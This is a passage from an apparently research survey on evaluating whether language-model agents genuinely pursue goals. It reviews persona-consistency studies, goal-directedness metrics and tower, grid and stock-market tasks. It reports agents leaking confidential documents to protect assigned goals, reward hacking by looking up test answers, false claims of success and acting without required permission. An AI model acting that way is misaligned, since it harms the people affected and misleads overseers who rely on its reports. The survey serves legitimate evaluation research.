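Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared predictions with behavior in the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The agent plays the first player, so the amount it sends serves as a measure of its character's trust.

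Before the game, the researchers asked each model in three ways how traits such as age, education or openness would affect behavior. In the first, the model ranked the levels of a trait by how trusting such people would be, without a description of the game. In the second, it ranked them after reading the rules. In the third, it estimated how many dollars people at each level would send. The model then played the game as 50 different personas, and the researchers compared its predictions with the amounts it sent.

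Agreement was measured with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Median correlations ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. All three models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2 27B) ranked the levels of openness in the same order as their personas' later behavior. For education, the correlation was negative for every model and every question. Explaining the game first did not improve agreement overall. When the models estimated dollars, they also greatly exaggerated the influence of some traits, attributing over 50 percentage points more of the variation in giving to openness than it accounted for in play.

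Mannekote and colleagues then added a model's own predictions to its role-playing prompt. This raised the correlation between the predictions and the personas' behavior from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but Gemma's fell from 0.40 to about zero. Altered predictions worked poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.30 even when the new ranking closely resembled the original. Evidently, writing a belief into a prompt does not guarantee that the agent will act on it.

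At the individual level, a model playing one persona had to forecast its own payments over several rounds. The model knew that the second player followed a fixed rule, returning $1, $3 or $5 each time. In most cases, the forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, up to the six-round limit. The smaller Llama was an exception when the second player returned $3 or $5.

These results are weaker evidence of empty role-play than the paper's title might suggest. Predicting how educated people behave doesn't commit an educated character to behaving that way, and a sincere person can still predict their own spending badly. The measurements are also coarse; citizenship, for example, has only two levels, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The models date from 2024, and the researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length might do better.

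### From one letter to a tool call

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found a much closer match between what the model said and what it did, though they studied only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harmful actions to make 252 conflicts. In each, the model must either take the harmful action or lose the goal. In one conflict, the only way to keep a regional hospital from closing permanently is to send confidential documents to an unauthorized outsider.

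The model first chooses between harm and refusal with a single letter, A or B. It then receives an instruction to act and calls one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines it. The researchers wrote the letter into the transcript themselves and let the model continue, so they could see what follows each choice, including choices the model would rarely make. The model called the harmful tool in 2,483 of 2,520 responses after the letter for harm, and in 71 of 2,520 after the letter for refusal.

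Let w be the probability that the model picks the letter for harm, and let q₁ and q₀ be the probabilities of a harmful action after the harmful letter and the refusal letter. Then

P(harmful action) = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₀

The fitted values are q₁ = 0.981 and q₀ = 0.034. If w is 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.981 + 0.4 × 0.034 ≈ 0.60, so the probability of the letter is nearly equal to the probability of the action.

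This is strong evidence that the letter steers the tool call, but weaker evidence that a goal steers either one. The call comes directly after the letter and offers the same two options. The letter also steered the call when the researchers had inserted it against the model's own inclination. A model that only continues the transcript consistently would also match its call to the letter. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that traits such as harmfulness can in some settings mirror the model's earlier behavior in the conversation.

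The match also loosened when Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The model still answered with a letter, and they compared its logit margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for the harmful letter and the refusal letter. A margin d corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The fitted relationship was

margin in the story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin in the bare question

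A conflict with a margin of 5 in the bare question has a 99% probability of the harmful answer. In the story, its predicted margin is about −2, or a probability of about 12%. The stories therefore pushed the model strongly toward refusal, but the conflicts stayed in roughly the same order from least to most likely to end in harm (rank correlation 0.69). The stories added concrete detail as well as fiction, and without an equally detailed factual version, the experiment can't separate their effects.

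The form of the answer also mattered when the stories were held fixed. The model described a harmful action 47.8% of the time when asked to state its next action in a sentence, but took one 73.8% of the time when it had to choose one of five tools and call it. Using this model's descriptions to predict its tool calls would therefore have underestimated the rate of harmful actions by 26 percentage points.

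### Runs that never reach the decision

A rate such as 73.8% combines how often the model settles the conflict at all with how it settles it. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two:

P(harmful action) = P(reaches a resolution) × P(harmful, given a resolution)

Suppose two agents each take the harmful action in 10 of 100 runs. The first refuses in the other 90, so it makes a choice in every run and its harm rate is 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10. The second refuses in only two runs and spends the remaining 88 reading emails without making a choice, so its harm rate is 0.12 × 0.83 ≈ 0.10. The overall rates are the same, but the second agent chose harm in 10 of the 12 runs in which it made a choice, and it might become much more harmful if it got better at reading email.

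Moving the 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox produced a similar result. When the prompt stated the facts and said that the harmful action was the only way to keep the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs. When the model was given the relevant emails but had to work out what to do, the rate fell to 25.4%. When it also had to find and open the emails, the rate was 2.8%.

Only about 13% of the runs behind that last figure ended in refusal, while 84% ended in neither harm nor refusal, so the figure doesn't show that the model almost always refuses. Of the runs that ended in harm or refusal, roughly one in six was harmful. The remaining runs may not all be cases of an agent getting lost, because that category also includes safe alternatives and appeals to someone else. The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed with the LLM judge on 25.

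The same distinction is useful for harmless goals. If an agent on the dock rarely searches the locked shed for green crates, it may have considered searching and decided against it, or it may never have noticed the shed. Only the first case is evidence about how the agent acts on its goal.

### When words and deeds agree

Agreement is also very high in poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language-model agents play Texas Hold'em and write their decision on a labeled line before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted that line in 0.7% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%. When a simple program tried to extract the decision from free-text reasoning instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% and 22.0%. The agents mentioned several possible moves as they reasoned, and the program often picked the wrong one. An evaluator could easily mistake these extraction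 errors for real contradictions between what a model says and what it does.

The gap in Wang's experiment came earlier, between Haiku's reasoning and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, noted that it needed only 16.7%, and restated a rule under which it should raise. It then decided only to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and did so. When Haiku misapplied its own rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so they were partly due to habit rather than lack of ability.

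A model can also fail to act on information it can report correctly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid chose to walk into a wall. When asked separately about the same position, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

The gap between what a persona says and what the agent does is wider when the persona's statements are general. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models an agreeable persona. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but their tendency to change an answer to match a user's opinion hardly moved (0.03). Across all the traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between self-description and behavior were statistically significant, and barely half of those ran in the direction known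 from research on people. These results are good reason to be cautious about personality questionnaires. But the agreeableness result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a vegan persona ordering meat would be, because someone can be agreeable without giving up a moral judgment.

How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favored in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in every abstract comparison, and about 0.7 when it could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below. A low correlation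 may therefore mean only that the model had no firm preference. Reminding the models of their stated rankings did not reliably make them more consistent, and it made the Claude models less so.

These studies suggest that an agent's statements predict its actions well when they name a specific action and the action follows immediately, and less well when they describe a general disposition, answer a separate question, or come from a simpler setting than the one in which the agent acts. This pattern comes from comparing different models and tasks, and no single experiment has varied all of these factors. Statements and actions can differ even more in long runs, where an agent may be asked about its goal hundreds of steps after reading it.

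### Keeping a trait without pursuing a goal

Even perfect consistency with a persona wouldn't show that an agent pursues a goal effectively. The agent playing the vegan passes by rejecting dishes that contain meat, so it only has to remember the profile and read the menu. It doesn't have to plan, act in a particular order, or recover from a failed attempt. In the dock example, an agent that never loads a blue crate acts consistently with its character's tastes whether it delivers three green crates or none.

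Ward and colleagues similarly distinguish traits from intentions. They treat a character trait as a pattern in a model's responses. To test for an intention, they change the situation so that the outcome the model may intend will happen anyway, and see whether the model changes its response. For example, if a user reports a heart attack, a model may tell them to call an ambulance. If it intended to get an ambulance there, it should give different advice, such as taking an aspirin, once the user says one is on the way.

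Suppose the persona's goal in the dinner errand is to make sure a vegan guest has something to eat. A test could send the agent a message saying that a friend has already ordered the guest a vegan meal. An agent pursuing the goal can stop there, but one that only makes the choices expected of a vegan host may go on to order another chickpea curry.

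## Scoring results against chance and ability

In the dinner errand, the guest either has a meal or doesn't, but most goals can be partly achieved. For these, an evaluator can compute an outcome score from the environment state, such as the number of green crates on the north dock. However, that count reflects ability and luck as well as effort.

An agent's lack of ability can make outcome scores badly misleading. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether computer-use agents keep pursuing a goal when doing so is unsafe or infeasible. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, showed an intention to continue in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases, but carried it out in only 21.1% and 17.7%. They were mostly incapable of following through, but would look cautious if judged by outcomes alone. The intention figures are also imperfect, because they depend partly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

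Researchers have proposed two formal corrections, one that compares an agent's choices with chance and one that compares its results with its abilities.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Its definition uses a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. An agent is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices better than chance by assuming it optimizes that function.

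Real agents make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for them. MacDermott and colleagues imagine an optimizer that chooses each action a with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and β represents competence. At β = 0 this optimizer chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The evaluator finds the β that best predicts the real agent and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

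goal-directedness = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, P_β(choice) is the probability that the imagined optimizer would have made the same choice, and n is the number of options. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

Suppose an agent on the dock repeatedly has to choose between a green crate and a blue one at the same distance, and picks the green one with probability p. The formula then reduces to

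score per choice = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An agent that picks green 90% of the time scores 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats per choice. One that picks green half the time scores 0, and one that always picks green scores the maximum of 0.69. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example, which heads for a piece of cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19.

The scores add up over choices, which helps to rule out luck. If the agent picks green in 27 of 30 choices, the total is about 11 nats, so its record is about 60,000 times more probable for an optimizer of that competence than for a coin. If it makes only three choices and picks green each time, the ratio is 8, and luck remains a real possibility. Both ratios are slightly too high, because the evaluator fits β to the same choices being scored.

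Oddly, an agent that picks green only 10% of the time also scores 0.37 on this measure, because its choices are just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

The evaluator's choice of which outcome to score matters more. Any agent that acts predictably is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. The ardent agent would score very well if the target were praise for green crates. To learn whether it pursues green crates, the evaluator has to define the target in terms of the crates themselves.

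Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure fails when the goal is out of reach. They imagine the mouse in a grid without cheese, where no route is better than any other, so wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that an agent always scores zero on a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They get a similar result by replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves.

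They are right, but the objection seems less damaging than it sounds. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The empty grid is a bad test, and the dock would be too if a conveyor belt carried every crate to the north dock whatever the agent did. An evaluator can catch this beforehand by checking that different ways of acting lead to different counts.

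A more serious limitation for the study of language-model agents is that comparison with chance cannot separate weak motivation from poor ability. An agent that picks green 60% of the time scores only 0.02 nats per choice, whether it hardly cares about the goal or cares a great deal but keeps misreading the labels. MacDermott and colleagues also tested their method only on small grid worlds, and they warn that the computation may be intractable in larger settings.

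### Correcting for ability

Tom Everitt, who worked on that paper, later led a team that tried to separate willingness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (achievable return − random return)

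The return is the total reward on the task, averaged over many runs. The random return is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the achievable return is what this agent would get if it made full use of its measured abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did everything it could, 0 means it did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 shows that the evaluator underestimated the agent's abilities.

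Suppose that in a shorter run on the dock, random actions deliver 4 green crates, and separate tests of driving, lifting and reading the inventory show that both agents could deliver 20. The ardent agent delivers 6 and the plain agent 17. Their scores are

ardent agent: (6 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.125

plain agent: (17 − 4) / (20 − 4) ≈ 0.81

A third agent also delivers 6 crates, but the tests show that it steers too badly to deliver more than 7. It scores (6 − 4) / (7 − 4) ≈ 0.67. It delivers as many crates as the ardent agent, but it was limited mainly by its steering, while the ardent agent left most of its ability unused.

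The achievable return is the hard part to estimate, and personas add to the difficulty. If the ardent agent also gives speeches during the driving test, it will look like a poor driver, and its low count in the main task will look like the best it can do. It therefore seems safer to measure ability with a plain prompt and use the persona only in the main task.

An agent can also fall short because it is wrong about its situation. Okcu and colleagues, who studied a model moving through a grid, separate this from a failure to act on what the model knows. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its choices. They then divided the value lost in each move into loss from not choosing the best move given those beliefs and loss from uncertainty about its position and circumstances. When the model had to move without reasoning first, the loss from choice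 averaged 0.47 and the loss from uncertainty 0.21. After reasoning, the averages were 0.27 and 0.31, so the moves fitted the estimated beliefs better even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Because the preferences were estimated from the model's own choices, this is evidence that the model acted consistently, not that it pursued the goal in the prompt. The estimated preferences also predicted only 45% of its moves from new positions, with four moves to choose from.

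### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues tested their formula on eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. An agent could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9-centimeter block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.9 centimeters, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3. There were four main tasks:

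- In information gathering, the agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could learn only by measuring.
- In cognitive effort, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible. It only had to state the answer.
- In plan and execute, it also had to build the two towers. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update had a 20% chance of including a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
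- The combined task was the same, except that the agent had to measure the blocks first.

The researchers tested a model on smaller tasks to find out what it could achieve. For information gathering, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then took the true heights of all the blocks, added errors drawn from that record, and built a tower from the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of these towers over 10,000 simulations was the achievable return, and the average for two randomly chosen blocks was the random return. For the other tasks, they also measured how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it worked out tower heights, how well it picked the best arrangement, and how reliably it built one on request.

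No model fully used its abilities in every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both appeared to fall slightly short in information gathering and in the combined task. The clearest sign of missing effort was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then built a suboptimal tower without doing so.

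Motivating prompts had a modest effect. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first prompt improved its results in information gathering and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below what it could achieve. A passionate persona is a kind of motivating prompt, so this is some reason to doubt that passion in the prompt produces much extra effort, although the test covered only one model and one task.

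A low score could also mean that the model has each skill but cannot combine them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole. Everitt and colleagues tested whether models do worse simply because the text of a larger task is longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. In the logs, the models nearly always understood that they had to measure before building, but none reliably realized without a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from poor planning, and some may come from training that rewards short answers, which conflicts with a goal that requires repeated measurement.

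The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and only if performance on the parts predicts how well a fully committed agent would do on the whole. Few real jobs meet these conditions. Everitt and colleagues hope that scores on suitable tasks will also be informative about other tasks, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four. The order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, but all of these tasks took place in the same world of blocks.

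The tasks may also be too easy by now. The best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1 on some of them, which left little room to measure improvement. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because these tended to invent the environment's responses, but most of today's agents use such models. No one seems to have published a rerun of the block tasks on current models.

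The closest recent measurements come from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tested 14 models in 47 simulated worlds based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. In a typical case, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and the patient's consent, and order the walker. It passes if it achieves all the required outcomes without breaking a rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed in 29.8% of runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 44.0%. When given a tested route through each case, they passed in 91.5% and 97.2%.

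The tested route removes the need to find a plan, which is itself an ability, so the ratio of 29.8 to 91.5 doesn't mean that Gemini used a third of its ability. The comparison shows that the models could carry out a good plan much more reliably than they could devise one, but it doesn't show how hard they tried to devise one. When Vasudevan and colleagues turned down the setting that controls how much the models reason, the pass rates fell to 10.6% and 17.0%, so the user can adjust at least part of what looks like effort.

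Some failures look more like a lack of effort. Of the 1,053 runs across all models that missed a required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished with work still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. But the agents may have believed they were done, since 32% of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed success were wrong.

### Swapping the goal

A high score doesn't show that the goal in the prompt caused the result, even after correcting for ability. To test for this, the evaluator runs a swapped-goal control. The agent, yard and persona stay the same, but the prompt tells the agent to care about blue crates instead of green ones. The invented numbers below compare the plain agent with one that only tidies the nearest crates, which happen to be green.

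| | Green crates delivered when told to deliver green | Green crates delivered when told to deliver blue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 17 | 4 |
| Tidying agent | 17 | 16 |

Both agents have an ability-corrected score of 0.81 in the first run. But when the goal changes, the plain agent's result changes by 13 crates and the tidying agent's by only one. An agent that only plays the role would talk about blue instead of green but deliver crates in much the same pattern.

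The new goal should be about as difficult as the old one. If the blue crates are heavier, deliveries may drop for reasons unrelated to the agent's commitment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compared an agent's moves through a grid with the best possible moves. They then swapped its starting point and destination, which keeps the shortest route the same length, and also rotated and mirrored the grids. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, so it was evidently heading for the destination rather than following a habit such as drifting toward one corner.

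A fuller swap, in which the goal itself is reversed, comes from Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Their agents managed a fund in a simulated stock market where an investment could serve either profit or low emissions, but not both. The researchers computed the score from the portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) / total money

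A drift of 0 means all the money serves the goal, and 1 means all of it works against the goal. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct the agent to maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the prompt to instruct the same agent to minimize emissions for ten more. They counted an agent as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8.

The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually succeeded. A portfolio of profitable stocks in the first phase therefore did not distinguish agents that would follow a new goal from agents that wouldn't. But the failures don't show that Qwen and Claude had ignored the original goal. Their context contained 15 steps of their own profit-seeking, and Menon and colleagues could not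 tell whether they had overlooked the new prompt or chosen to keep the old goal. Starting a fresh run with the new goal would avoid this ambiguity.

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded runs partway, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and asked a model to continue, with the option of asking what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when there was a real choice to make.

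Continuing isn't necessarily foolish, since the earlier steps contain hints about what the user wanted. The second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more worrying because they gave the model a complete new task, for which the recorded next action was wrong, and counted how often it took that action anyway. The rate generally rose as they fine-tuned smaller models on examples of agents at work. In one case, a model holding a phone correctly restated its new task, to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone in a drawer as in the old recording. Their explanation is that a model can often predict the next action in a training example from the situation alone, so it has little need to learn from the task description. An agent trained this way may do well on familiar goals but fail when someone changes the goal.

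### When the score rises and the goal is not met

All these methods assume that the score measures the goal. If the surrounding program counts green crates by reading their labels, an agent with a printer can relabel the blue ones. In this example of reward hacking, the count rises and the formulas give the agent a perfect score, although no additional green crates reach the dock.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take such a shortcut when they could also do the work honestly. They asked agents to build programs that predict a number or a label from a table of data, and to get the best possible score on a public test set. In one task, the rows came from a limited set of sources, such as users or devices, and each value had three components:

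value = part predictable from the data + fixed offset for the source + noise

In one task, the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. This would improve its public score but not its score on a hidden test set, which was made up of new sources. A second task contained near-copies of the test rows. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so the expected accuracy without cheating was 50%.

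Two LLM judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with shared sources and 16.3% for the coin flips. Among runs that predicted a number, the typical error grew by 1.005 from the public to the hidden test when the judges had found hacking, and by 0.012 otherwise. The judges had seen the hidden results, which partly explains this agreement. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. The largest drop was 24.4 points, for GPT-5.4.

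Six of the seven agents usually showed in their records that they had recognized the problem, so ignorance explains few of these cases. The results also don't show a lack of optimization, because the basic prompt asked for a high public score and looking up the answers is a very effective way to pursue one. Once the prompt also requires methods that work on new data, the same behavior fails the stated goal. Prasad and colleagues could detect the difference because they kept a second score hidden from the agents. In the dock example, a person could make a similar check by inspecting the crates after the run.

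A score can also miss part of the goal even when the agent isn't trying to game it. In the patient-advocacy tests, agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke a rule in 254 of them, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but passed in only 52.5%. Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case and found that those that broke a rule took six more steps on average, so the agents weren't saving effort. If the goal is to get the patient a walker with the patient's consent, a score based only on whether the patient gets the walker gives too much credit.

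### Comparing rival goals

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the same behavior may fit the description with or without it. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

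An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. In a small grid world, they enlarged the goal area from one square to four and calculated the best strategy each time. The strategy's score on the actual goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained the strategy, the score stayed high. The strategy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like pursuit of a narrower goal covering only those squares.

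This rules out finding the one true description of an agent's goal by watching what it does. But telling performance from pursuit requires something easier, which is to compare a few specific explanations of the same behavior. Suppose one hypothesis is that the agent wants green crates on the dock, and the other is that it moves whatever is nearest. The evidence for the first over the second is

Σ ln [ P(choice | wants green) / P(choice | takes nearest) ]

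Suppose each hypothesis allows for a 10% error rate. When the nearest crate is green, both predict the same choice, so the ratio is 1 and even a thousand such choices add no evidence. When a blue crate is nearer, each choice of green adds ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 nats and each choice of blue subtracts the same amount. An agent that picks green in 34 of 40 such cases provides (34 − 6) × 2.2 ≈ 62 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the first hypothesis. Chance is usually a much weaker alternative explanation than a plausible habit, so it is better to use a limited number of runs on situations where the goal and the habit call for different actions.

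Arghal and colleagues made a comparison of this kind using grids with two equally short routes to the destination and a useless key on one of them. Their otherwise competent agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the destination slightly less often than in identical grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). Its behavior seems to reflect both the goal and an attraction to objects that usually matter in such puzzles.

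Such comparisons don't require an estimate of the achievable return, so they avoid the problem of dividing a task into parts. They are also less affected by saturation. An agent that delivers every green crate can't improve its count, but its choices between a near blue crate and a distant green one are still informative.

When the cheese is missing, nothing the agent does can affect the goal, so a hypothesis about outcomes favors no action over any other, and comparing it with a rival hypothesis doesn't help. The evaluator has to change the test or add an assumption about what the agent believes. For example, a mouse that expects cheese somewhere should search the unexplored corners first, even in an empty grid.

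Comparison deals with only part of the granularity problem. An evaluator can distinguish "green crates on the dock" from "green crates on the dock before noon" by letting the clock run past noon and seeing whether the agent continues, but can't distinguish two descriptions that predict the same actions in every situation anyone can set up. The result also depends on which hypotheses the evaluator thought of. An evaluator who considers only "wants green" and "takes nearest" may overlook an agent that works hard only while someone is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about objectivity therefore stands, though they accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

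## Obstacles, setbacks and long tasks

When a run goes smoothly, an agent that performs a goal and one that pursues it may do the same things. On the dock, both may drive up and down the main lane, because that is how people usually move crates. Suppose a truck then breaks down and blocks the lane, but a longer route behind the sheds stays open. An agent that performs the goal can keep following the usual routine, perhaps complaining about the truck. An agent that pursues the goal effectively has to find the route behind the sheds, which the prompt never mentions. The test is fair only if another route exists and the agent is able to find it.

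How long an agent keeps trying is a poor measure of pursuit, because language models can get stuck in loops and an agent may drive into the truck forty times. Determined characters in stories also try again after failing, so a second attempt may be part of the performance. A new attempt is more informative if it differs from the failed one in a way that gets around the obstacle. It is also informative if the agent stops when trying can no longer help, for example when it wants crates on the dock but the dock has burned down.

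### A tower that falls down

Everitt and colleagues, who proposed comparing an agent's results with what its abilities allow, also tested persistence directly. They asked models to build a tower from 15 blocks and made the tower collapse once it reached a set height. Each model could then give up or start again, and the researchers recorded the average height it achieved.

The five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked in roughly the same order as on the main measure of goal-directedness, but the three Gemini models did not. Agreement among five models is fairly weak evidence that the two tests measure the same thing. Height also depends on how well a model stacks blocks, so a strongly goal-directed model that stacks them poorly could score badly.

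A model that rebuilds after a collapse is doing more than reciting a fixed sequence of moves that ends with a finished tower, but it can rebuild by repeating the moves that worked before. In a harder version, the tower could fall only when one particular block is at the bottom. An agent pursuing height should eventually put that block somewhere else, whereas an agent in a loop would keep rebuilding the same tower.

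Psychologists sometimes measure persistence with tasks that demand more and more work for the same reward. The block-measuring test that Everitt and colleagues used is similar because each further measurement helps less than the last. Models that were more goal-directed in the main tasks generally took more measurements here. However, some of the weaker models got stuck in loops and kept measuring, so the researchers compared medians, which a few very long runs distort less than means. They acknowledge that a count of measurements can't separate habit from deliberate effort. Extra measurements would be stronger evidence of deliberate effort if an agent took them only when two blocks were almost the same height.

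Their two-tower task, in which one action in five was replaced by a random one, is a better test of recovery because an agent has to notice and correct misplaced blocks rather than just carry out the next planned step. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built towers as well within this larger task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

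### Walls and rotated maps

Arghal and colleagues studied how an agent finds its way around walls. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a destination one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with a single path between any two points. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They found the best moves with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and calculated

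accuracy = moves that begin a shortest route from the agent's current square / all moves

Accuracy fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in the mazes. Part of the drop in the mazes occurs because only one direction is correct at each step. On an open floor, two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer, so random moves would be right about half the time.

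These figures show that the agents weren't wandering aimlessly. The scores on open floors are weak evidence of planning, because an agent can score perfectly there by always moving closer to the destination. In a maze, that rule leads into dead ends, so 66.6% may be the more impressive result. Researchers could check this by running the rule through the same mazes and comparing the scores.

The decline is also a reason not to treat every failure as evidence of a lack of commitment. The agent made more mistakes as routes became harder to work out, as we would expect if it pursued the destination but planned imperfectly.

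The researchers found no significant change when they rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped start and destination. This is evidence against habits tied to the layout, such as a preference for moving right and down, the direction English text runs. But these tests can't rule out the simple rule of moving closer to the destination, which works equally well on a rotated map.

The walls were visible from the start and never moved, so the agent faced obstacles but no setbacks. Arghal and colleagues showed the agent the whole map partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones, often backtracked needlessly when they saw only part of it. They also ended runs at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, so an agent could not earn credit for persistence by moving back and forth. A natural next step would be to add a wall across the agent's path halfway through a run and compare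 its next moves with the best ones on the new map.

### Goals that drift

In a long run, the agent's own history can become the obstacle. The prompt states the goal once, and tens of thousands of words may follow, some of them favoring a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested the effect in the simulated stock market that Menon and colleagues later adopted, where maximizing profit and minimizing emissions require opposite investments. Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline in which nothing pushed the agent toward the other goal:

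drift through actions = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2.

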